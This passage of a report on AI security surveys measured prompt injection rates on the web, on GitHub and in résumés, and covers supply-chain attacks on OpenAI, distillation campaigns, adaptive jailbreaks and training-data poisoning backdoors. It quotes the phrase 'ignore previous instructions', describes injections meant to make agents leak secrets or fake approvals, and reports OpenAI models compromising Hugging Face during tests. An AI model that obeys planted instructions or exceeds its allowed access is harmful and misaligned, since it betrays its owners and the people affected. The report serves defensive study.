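If AI systems made new flaws cheap to find, states would have little reason to save their zero-days for the most valuable targets. In the earlier example, an operation cost $1 million and carried a 10% risk of exposing a secret method worth $50 million in future uses. The risk added an expected cost of $5 million, so the state would save the method for targets worth more than $6 million. The method's future uses are worth $50 million only because it's hard to replace. If an AI system could find an equally good flaw for $10,000, exposure would cost the state about $10,000, and the expected cost of the risk would drop to $1,000. Criminals with the same tools could also afford to use zero-days on ordinary companies.

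That would make today's ratio of known flaws to zero-days a bad guide to next year's. It would not necessarily make new classes of attack more common, since a model that searches for flaws can find plenty of familiar ones, such as memory errors and missing permission checks. Defenders can run the same searches on their own code before release, but for products they buy, they have to wait for the supplier to find the flaw and release a patch.

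## What attackers have done to AI systems and their developers

Breach statistics for ordinary software are little guide to attacks on models and agents, and nobody keeps an equivalent of the KEV catalog for such attacks. Three groups of researchers have come closest to a base rate by looking for prompt injection in text that AI systems read from strangers on web pages, on the code-sharing site GitHub and in job applications.

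### Three searches for prompt injection

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions." Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed them and kept 15,387 real instances. Of these, 12,075 came from the 1.2 billion addresses, a rate of about 10 per million. The other 3,312 came from targeted searches of two other databases.

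Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instances. The most common one, a command for the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

To measure the effect, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injected instructions and had 13 models summarize the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Models followed the instruction less often when the format kept the page's code, perhaps because the code showed that the instruction was hidden. Some of that difference is misleading, though, since about a quarter of the runs with the rawest format failed, mainly because the page was too long for the model.

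On GitHub, programmers report problems in posts called issues and propose changes in pull requests. Many projects now have agents that read these posts, which anyone with an account can write. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. After two rounds of sorting by AI models, they removed text copied from the projects' own templates and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

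They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems. Of these, 43 were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items. Before the manual review, the AI models had labeled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but only 32 of those labels were right. The automated count alone would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools. Four models never obeyed, but the fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%).

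*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,682 résumés that hireEZ, a recruiting company, collected between 2019 and 2025. Software looked for text that a person couldn't see, such as white letters on a white page, and a language model then judged whether the applicant had hidden it on purpose. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

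| Where | Items searched | What the researchers found | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1.2 billion addresses | 12,075 injections, about 10 per million | At most 8%, for small models reading plain text |
| GitHub | 142.7 million posts | 43 attacks, about 0.3 per million | 19% for one small model, 0% for four others |
| Résumés | 196,682 | 2,030 with hidden text, about 10,000 per million | Not measured |

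The résumé figure is less certain than the sample size suggests. In a manual check, about 14% of the detectors' flags were false alarms, which would lower the rate to roughly 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues also inspected 100 résumés that the detectors had not flagged and found no hidden text. But finding none in 100 only rules out a rate above about 3% among unflagged résumés, so the true overall rate could be several times the one they reported.

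### Why most of these texts are not attacks

The three rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Many of the injections on the web come from site owners who don't want AI companies to collect their pages. Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instances by purpose, and some instances had more than one.

| Purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
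| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

It is debatable whether the largest group counts as attacks. Nakibly and Babo call a text an attack if it is meant to make an agent act against its owner's interests, regardless of who wrote it. By that rule, a website operator who tells an unauthorized data-collecting program to return random numbers is attacking the program's owner, though most people would probably call it self-defense.

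The rate is much lower under a narrower definition that counts only the 13 attempts to steal data and the 157 injections with instructions to run harmful commands, such as deleting a database. Even if all 170 came from the 1.2 billion addresses, the rate would be about one in 7 million, the same order of magnitude as the rate on GitHub.

On GitHub, only 2% of the hidden texts were attacks, while two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents. One project's agents, for example, leave hidden notes to claim tasks so that two of them don't start the same one. Other texts were instructions on which language an AI reviewer should write in, or requests for contributors' agents to identify themselves.

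More than 90% of the job applicants Zhang and colleagues caught trying to mislead the screening system hid extra skills or experience in their résumés, rather than instructions to the system. This trick works, if at all, by fooling a keyword search. It already appeared in résumés from 2019, before companies commonly used language models for screening. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions.

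This matters for anyone deciding what to defend against. Zhang and colleagues tested three existing prompt injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. Two of the detectors found only five and seven of the 100. The third found 87, but more than 99% of its alarms were false. Researchers had built these tools to recognize instructions, and most applicants were doing something simpler and older. (The 100 were all cases that Zhang's own detectors had flagged, so the test can't show fairly how much better the new detectors are.)

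Hidden text can help an applicant when few others use it. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on invented résumés for an IT support job. As more candidates added hidden text, each one gained less from it, and when most or all did, nobody had a systematic advantage. *ResumeShield* (2026), a later paper on defending these systems, summarizes experiments with a similar result, in which the trick raised an applicant's rank when the candidates were about equally good and few of them cheated. At a rate of 1%, cheating is rare enough to meet the second condition in many applicant pools.

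None of the three datasets shows a steady rise in attacks. In the dataset with the longest history, the share of résumés with hidden text rose from 0.6–0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025. On GitHub, the complete record for June to September 2026 has 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks in successive months, and a single account made 11 of the June attacks in one day. There is some evidence that attacks on the web are increasing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

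### Rare attacks on privileged agents

Attacks were rare, at one per 3.3 million posts, but the attackers chose their targets deliberately. Of the 43 attacks on GitHub, 19 targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. More than half addressed a specific agent that the project used, such as one that sorts new issues. In nine cases the attacker named the agent's tools or output fields, which required reading the project's setup files first.

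These agents attract attackers because they often hold access keys. The most common goal, in 19 attacks, was to make the agent reveal its secrets. Eight other attacks tried to falsify the agent's verdict, for example by getting a security filter to report that it had already approved the post.

Attacks make up a far larger share of posts on a prominent project than on GitHub as a whole. Nakibly and Babo list four attacks on Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding tool, between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's posts in sequence, and the first attack was number 21,573 and the last was 28,901, or about one attack per 1,800 posts. The true rate is probably a little lower, because this count begins and ends with an attack and the sequence leaves out comments, but it is still more than a thousand times the GitHub average.

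The success rate also depends on the target. Seven of the eight attacks that worked on gpt-5.6-luna were among the 17 aimed at agents that sort issues, a success rate of 41% for that group. If a project used such a model to sort issues and received four attacks of this kind, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − (1 − 0.41)⁴ ≈ 88%

assuming that the attacks succeed independently. Projects have a good reason to use a small model for this job, since the agent runs on every new issue and a large model would cost more. The calculation is only a rough guide, because each model answered once and the simulated agents had simpler instructions than real ones.

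The stronger models resisted the attack but did not always return an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 returned none in 22 of the 43 runs, compared with six after the researchers removed the hidden text. An attacker who only wanted to stop a project from processing its issues would consider that a success.

In the replays, removing the hidden text stopped every attack that had worked. But removing all hidden text would also delete the notes that projects leave for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only text hidden by outsiders. They also advise projects not to give secrets to an agent that reads strangers' posts, which would limit the damage from visible instructions too.

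On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the post containing the attack.

OWASP attributed the small number of recorded prompt injection incidents to how hard teams work to defend against the attack. The GitHub results suggest that a shortage of attackers is at least part of the reason. The attackers who did try were fairly careful. Some may have been researchers testing for weaknesses, because six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works.

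Nakibly and Babo also identify an attack they haven't seen yet. In ten projects, hidden notes record that someone has approved a change or skipped a check, and an outsider could write the same note. Whether an agent would accept the outsider's note depends on whether the project checks who wrote it. This anticipatory research is practical because maintainers can look for the problem in an afternoon.

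### How attackers got into OpenAI through TanStack

The best-documented recent attack on an AI developer involved programming tools rather than its models. TanStack is a set of free programming tools that developers download from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They got their code into TanStack's automated release system, which published the malware under TanStack's name, so they didn't need to steal its npm password.

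Installing one of the packages ran a program that collected passwords and access keys and tried to spread by infecting any packages the victim maintained. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and reports that the wider campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that some of the compromised packages were tied to Mistral AI, another AI developer.

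The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and took a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps so that computers can confirm they are genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12. It hired an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the attackers had taken customer data or intellectual property, or misused the credentials.

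The method was a new chain of what GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) calls "three known vulnerability classes." OpenAI also had a very recent warning. On March 31, attackers had hijacked the account of the maintainer of Axios, another popular npm package, and published malicious versions of it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google blamed a North Korean group. One of OpenAI's automated processes for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version.

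OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) traces that incident to two missing settings. The process didn't require one exact version of a tool it used, and it had no minimum age for new packages. A minimum age blocks any package version published within, say, the past day, which helps because outsiders often discover malicious packages quickly. In the TanStack case, this took roughly 20 minutes, although InfoQ notes that the malware might have gone unnoticed for far longer if it hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

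A minimum package age is an attack-independent defense because it works the same way whether attackers hijacked an account or corrupted a release system. But security patches are also new packages, so a company that waits a day to install everything gives attackers an extra day to exploit known flaws. The company needs a way to install urgent patches sooner.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI sped up the rollout of this control and others, but did so in phases. When the TanStack attack came 41 days later, the two devices hadn't yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. That pace was fairly normal, since organizations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to completely fix a flaw in the KEV catalog.

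OpenAI therefore knew about the type of attack, had chosen a defense and had started installing it. A faster rollout would have helped those two employees, but more research into new attacks would not have. The incident also shows that having a control is a poor measure of protection, because a company may have installed it on 99% of its devices and an attacker can still get in through one of the others.

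### Campaigns to copy models

Other attacks on developers came through the services they offer to users. In February 2026, three leading US developers disclosed large campaigns to extract their models' abilities, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

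| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

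The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a legitimate customer could easily reach. Anthropic says that a single request from such a campaign may look harmless, and that the sign of a campaign is tens of thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts. Blocking accounts one by one achieves little because the companies bought access through resellers that replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

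Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for the other three companies combined. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added StepFun and Z.AI to the list and dated the activity back to at least late 2024. The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

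The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, which the company withholds from users. The campaign had begun by early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

Chinese commentators reject the accusations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. The first point is true, as Anthropic acknowledges, but it doesn't explain the fraudulent accounts. The second deserves some weight because Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and cites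 the campaigns as a reason for them. Outsiders also can't check the account records behind its attributions.

It's also hard to know how much damage the campaigns did. A count of exchanges measures how much a rival collected, but not how much its model improved or how many sales the original developer lost. Still, the attempts alone are useful for budgeting. A developer with a leading model should treat extraction as a current problem that will probably recur with each release, and should spend its money for defending against it mostly on verifying customers and spotting coordinated accounts.

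None of these disclosures confirms that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. Distillation copies some of a model's behavior without copying its weights, and OpenAI reported no loss of intellectual property in the TanStack attack. The earlier leaks that RAND counted weren't necessarily thefts, because someone with permission to hold the weights could have leaked them.

### How new these attacks were

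In July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while undergoing tests. The models used exposed credentials and a previously unknown flaw. There had been earlier warning signs.

| Level of novelty | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | Misuse of Ray to run attackers' jobs | People had disclosed the flaw but disagreed about whether it was one |
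| New flaw of a known class | TanStack | Three familiar weaknesses in a new combination |
| New flaw of a known class | Axios | A hijacked account, used to spread malware |
| New flaw of a known class | Attacks on GitHub agents | Prompt injection tailored to each target |
| New flaw of a known class | Hidden text in résumés | Mostly keyword stuffing, which is older than language models |
| New flaw of a known class | Extraction campaigns | Familiar distillation on a much larger scale, with some new ways to get at protected reasoning |
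| New flaw, probably of a known class | Hugging Face | Unknown flaw and exposed credentials, but an unusual attacker |
| New class of attack | No clear case | |

Some of these attacks don't fit the categories well. In the extraction campaigns against Claude, for instance, the companies used Anthropic's ordinary commercial service, which they reached through resellers because Anthropic doesn't sell it in China. What they exploited can barely be called a flaw. A catalog that sorted attacks by attacker instead of by method would have put the attack on Hugging Face in the last row.

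Even so, the table supports defending against documented attacks. Zhang and colleagues found the same preference for simple methods among job applicants, who wrote their injections as ordinary sentences and lists of skills. Academic papers describe injections that a computer optimizes against a particular model and that usually look like gibberish, but none of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained any.

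But seven cases are too few for the empty row to show that new classes of attack are rare. If one in five serious attacks belonged to a new class, there would be about a 21% chance of seeing none in seven (0.8⁷). The seven cases also include only attacks that companies or researchers recognized.

### What the record misses

The searches for prompt injection could find only what the researchers knew to look for. Khodayari and colleagues searched for a list of known phrases, so they would have missed attacks worded differently. They acknowledge that they could also have missed many attacks in languages other than English. A malicious website can also show its instructions only to AI agents and send a harmless page to all other visitors, including the programs that archive the web.

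Nakibly and Babo didn't rely on particular phrases, but they counted only hidden text, so an attacker who typed instructions in plain view would not appear among the 43. Their coverage before June 2026 was also thin because they relied on a public archive, which by August held only about 2% of the new issues they could collect directly. They describe their counts as lower bounds.

All three groups studied text they could obtain in bulk. Nobody has published a comparable search of private email, shared company documents or customer support chats. An assistant that reads email from strangers may also have access to confidential files, so attacks may do the most harm in the places researchers haven't searched.

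None of the three studies measured damage, either. Khodayari and colleagues tested models in simulations, as did Nakibly and Babo, and Zhang and colleagues had no data on who got an interview. The studies give a rate of attempts and a rough chance of success, but a developer also needs to know how much damage a successful attack does, and for that it has to rely on individual incidents.

The public learns of only some of those incidents. No general law requires AI developers to publicly disclose attacks on their systems. Existing reporting duties usually cover narrower events, such as a breach of personal data, and a confidential report to a regulator doesn't add to the public record. OpenAI had a practical reason to disclose both the Axios and TanStack incidents, because it needed its Mac users to install an update. A company could keep the theft of a research idea quiet, because its customers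 wouldn't need to do anything in response.

The victim may not know about an attack either. TanStack learned of its compromise from outside researchers, not its own monitoring. Those researchers could inspect the malicious packages because anyone can download them from npm. But they can't see into a developer's internal network, where copying model weights would leave no public evidence.

Even the disclosed incidents are not enough to calculate what share of AI developers have been compromised. OpenAI reported two supply-chain compromises in six weeks, but nobody has published how many other AI developers installed the same packages, how many checked, or how many found something and did not disclose it.

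## Whether AI systems differ from ordinary software in ways that matter

A developer with few counts of attacks on AI systems can usefully borrow rates from ordinary software only if AI systems break and recover in roughly the same way. This is doubtful because models are hard to repair, they mix instructions with data, their defenses often fail against attackers who adapt, poisoned training data is hard to find, and AI products change quickly.

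### Patching a program and retraining a model

When a program lacks a permission check, a programmer can find the line where the check belongs and add it. The fix covers every request that reaches that line and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. A model's refusal to help build a weapon depends on billions of parameters acting together, so there is no single line to fix, and the model uses the same parameters to translate letters and debug software. The developer instead trains the model on examples of requests it should have refused. The model then usually refuses similar requests more often, but nobody can read the parameters to check that it will refuse all of them, and it may also start refusing harmless requests.

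A weakness can survive the move to a new model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes a test by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. But a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked every time without any changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other jailbreaks worked 99.6% of the time and took 45 and 150 minutes.

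DeepSeek can't repair copies of its models that people have already downloaded. Users of ordinary software often put off updates, but they generally want the flaw fixed. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

The test doesn't show that the weakness was hard to repair, because DeepSeek may not have tried. Other FAR.AI results suggest that effort matters a great deal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which researchers split public jailbreaks into their components, automatically recombined them and tried them on four leading models. The researchers estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.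 They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Every weakness they found belonged to a known class and had an existing defense, although the strongest safeguards had taken more than a year of steady work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google disagrees and says such fixes require long-term work across several disciplines. The two sides may be talking about different kinds of fixes. A developer can quickly retrain a filter outside the model, but making the model itself resistant probably takes much longer.

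Some flaws outside AI are also impossible to patch. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and flaws in the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share routes for internet traffic. The industry blocks specific exploits where it can, makes attacks harder and adds layers of protection. AI developers treat jailbreaks in much the same way.

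AI systems are hard to repair, which strengthens the case for blocking whole classes of attack. In the earlier example of 300 flaws, each with a 1% chance of exploitation, fixing 30 only lowers the chance that attackers exploit at least one from 95% to 93% (1 − 0.99²⁷⁰). Blocking jailbreaks one at a time is even less useful, because attackers can keep writing new ones. A developer that publishes its model's weights should do more of its testing before release, since it can't repair the model afterward.

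### Instructions and data in one channel

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose an online shop looks up orders by customer name, and its program builds each SQL command by pasting in whatever the customer typed. An attacker can attempt what is called SQL injection by typing a name followed by some punctuation and a second command, and the database may run both commands.

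A parameterized query prevents SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the customer's name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database therefore treats whatever the customer typed as a name rather than as part of the command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of that blank. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model as one series of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. A developer can label the web page as data and train the model to ignore any orders in it. But the labels are just more tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey the orders. He thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the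 way they can eliminate SQL injection. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP also considers it an unresolved problem in the architecture of generative AI.

Cleaning text before processing it is also less reliable for AI models than for ordinary software. A database recognizes only exact punctuation, so a program can make an attacker's quotation marks harmless by altering them slightly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that models often treat the altered marks as real ones. They planted text that imitated the structure of the surrounding data, and in JSON, a common data format, it misled the six models they tested in 31% to 43% of attempts.

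The history of SQL injection makes the contrast between AI systems and ordinary software less sharp. People first described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that depended on SQL had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to make safer methods the default. A structural fix protects only the companies that use it, so attack rates for ordinary software include many attacks that victims could have prevented completely.

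Developers can also enforce the boundary outside the model, as CaMeL does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection in an agent with tools as "an authorization problem, not a content problem." On this view, developers should focus less on what the agent reads and more on controlling what it's allowed to do, which is familiar security work.

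Attacks can still fail most of the time even when no defense is guaranteed to stop them. Four of the five models in the GitHub replays never followed the planted instructions. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

The shared channel is a good reason to move money from detecting malicious text to limiting permissions. David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open private files. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not want to use a language model for the job. But these points don't justify studying new classes of attack, because prompt injection is already well documented.

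### Attackers who adapt to the defense

A patch for a memory error stops every attack that relies on it, whereas a defense trained on recorded jailbreaks may stop little besides those jailbreaks and close variations.

For *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, typically after testing against a fixed set of attacks or a weak automated one. When the team adapted its attacks to each defense, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario. An automated attack succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of those scenarios.

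These results show what determined attackers can do. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much harder each defense made an attack. A group of 500 people will also find more attacks than a single criminal would. Most injections that researchers have found on the web are much cruder, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks like these.

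Some later results are better. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defenses against prompt injection and found that some still gave protection when the attacks adapted, especially those that restrict the system around the model. However, one filter that had blocked every attack in a fixed test let 28% of adaptive attacks succeed.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports tests of newer models. Against the most robust, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 13% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could make only 150 queries, and 34% succeeded with the largest budget tested. A test that stopped at 150 queries would therefore have missed more than half of the successful attacks. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Nasr and colleagues, who tested different models and tasks.

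Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed tricks for disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that changed after each attempt.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has become less pessimistic about securing machine-learning systems. In 2023, FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* observed that ordinary software had become more secure over time, while machine-learning systems were often easy to exploit. It put the chance of solving this problem before AI transforms society at 20%. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave said he thought defenders had the advantage in one area, which was stopping models from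 giving detailed, extended help with harmful requests. An attacker can fool an image classifier with noise that no person would notice, but to get a long answer about a weapon, the attacker needs the model to understand the request and keep answering for thousands of words without triggering a monitor.

That reasoning applies less well to prompt injection, where an attacker may need the AI system to take only one wrong action, such as emailing a file. FAR.AI's leaderboard also left out adaptive attacks, so its $14,000 estimate doesn't show how well the two strongest models would resist them. Gleave thinks a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in weeks. Jailbreaks that take so long to find become valuable, and people may start saving them for important targets, as states do with zero-days.

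Developers can't solve the problem just by collecting more attacks, since a large collection may consist mostly of repeats of the same one. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack.

A failed attack can also be misleading. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist prompt injection, reports that an adaptive attack on its own defense failed. But the attacking program got no signal about which attempts came closer to working, so it couldn't improve. The paper therefore doesn't count the result as evidence of security and claims only that the method resists fixed attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* warns that researchers had mostly tested action-limiting defenses on fixed attacks too, so confidence in those defenses is partly premature.

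Replaying known attacks is still a cheap way to find obvious failures. The rest of the testing budget should go to skilled people who know how the defense works and have time to adapt their attacks to it. They will mostly find new flaws of known classes, so their work falls between patching documented flaws and searching for new classes of attack.

### Poisoned data that leaves few traces

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment so far on poisoning a model's initial training. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to install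 a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the poison enough to stop the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Some earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would control 0.1% of the text, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

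This result weakens the objection that real attackers can rarely alter as much training data as the attacks studied in poisoning research require. An attacker who needs only 250 documents still has to get them into the training data, but developers who train on the public web take text from almost anyone.

It also makes filtering harder. Suppose an attacker publishes 25,000 poisoned pages, the developer collects them all, and a filter removes 99%. The remaining 250 could still be enough to poison the model.

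Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor in a model because they rarely include the input that triggers it. Nobody can reliably find the backdoor by reading the model's parameters either, whereas outside researchers could read the malicious code in the TanStack packages. A low count of known poisoning cases would therefore be weak evidence that few had occurred.

But the experiment is a long way from a practical attack on a leading model:

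- Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to most attackers. More complicated behavior may need more documents, and a hidden loyalty would be far more complicated.
- The largest model was small by current standards.
- In a related test, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German. It gradually weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text.
- They didn't test whether a backdoor installed during initial training would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant.

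Souly and colleagues did get a more useful backdoor to work during fine-tuning, the later stage of training. It made two existing models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased one model's clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Data poisoning gives defenders an advantage they lack with jailbreaks, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This justifies spending some money on detection research before anyone confirms a serious case. Developers also have reason to keep good records of where training data came from, because if they later discover a new form of poisoning, they will need those records to find out which models it affects.

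### New models and tools

A security record describes the products that existed when it was compiled. An AI developer may release a new model every few months and connect it to a browser, a code editor or a company's files, and each connection gives attackers something new to try.

The same model can resist prompt injection with one tool and be vulnerable to it with another. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

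A developer that had measured only single attempts couldn't have worked out the risk from a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 86% of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁰), and at least one of 200 almost always would. The measured rate after 200 attempts was lower, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others.

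New attacks can also get around defenses that work well against older ones. In an attack that Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, the attacker disguises text as information the agent trusts, rather than giving the agent an order. For example, a stranger's comment on a software project may contain text that the agent mistakes for a comment by the project's maintainer. The agent still tries to do what its user asked, but it acts on false information. Ordinary planted instructions succeed against leading defenses at most 0.7% of the time, while this attack succeeds up to 50% of the time. It worked on coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three companies acknowledged the researchers' reports.

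Whether that is a new class of attack depends, as before, on how broad the categories are. Choi and colleagues call it a new category of indirect prompt injection, but the underlying mistake, failing to separate trusted data from untrusted data, is old. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a similar pattern in July 2026, when four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets ranged from Anthropic's browser agent to the notes that agents save for later, but all four attacks relied on the same flaw. The details of recorded attacks may therefore go out of date within months, while the general classes last much longer.

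Records of attacks on conventional software are also becoming outdated. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicted that AI would shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working attack, and Google's exploitation figures for 2026 are consistent with that prediction.

A developer should therefore pay for new tests whenever it changes the model or gives it another tool, rather than rely on earlier results. Some of this is anticipatory research, but it can be fairly cheap. For instance, before connecting an agent to email, a team can spend a few days working out what a stranger's message could make the agent do.

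### What stays the same

AI models run on ordinary servers, and the people who build them log in with ordinary accounts. Sinha and colleagues point out that most AI products consist of one or more models inside many layers of traditional software, and that attackers target the weakest part. Even if models fail in unusual ways, someone with a stolen password may not need to attack the model.

Specialists often test only one part of a product that combines AI with ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 69 papers on conventional red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the conventional teams attacked an AI component. All the AI teams did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software flaws.

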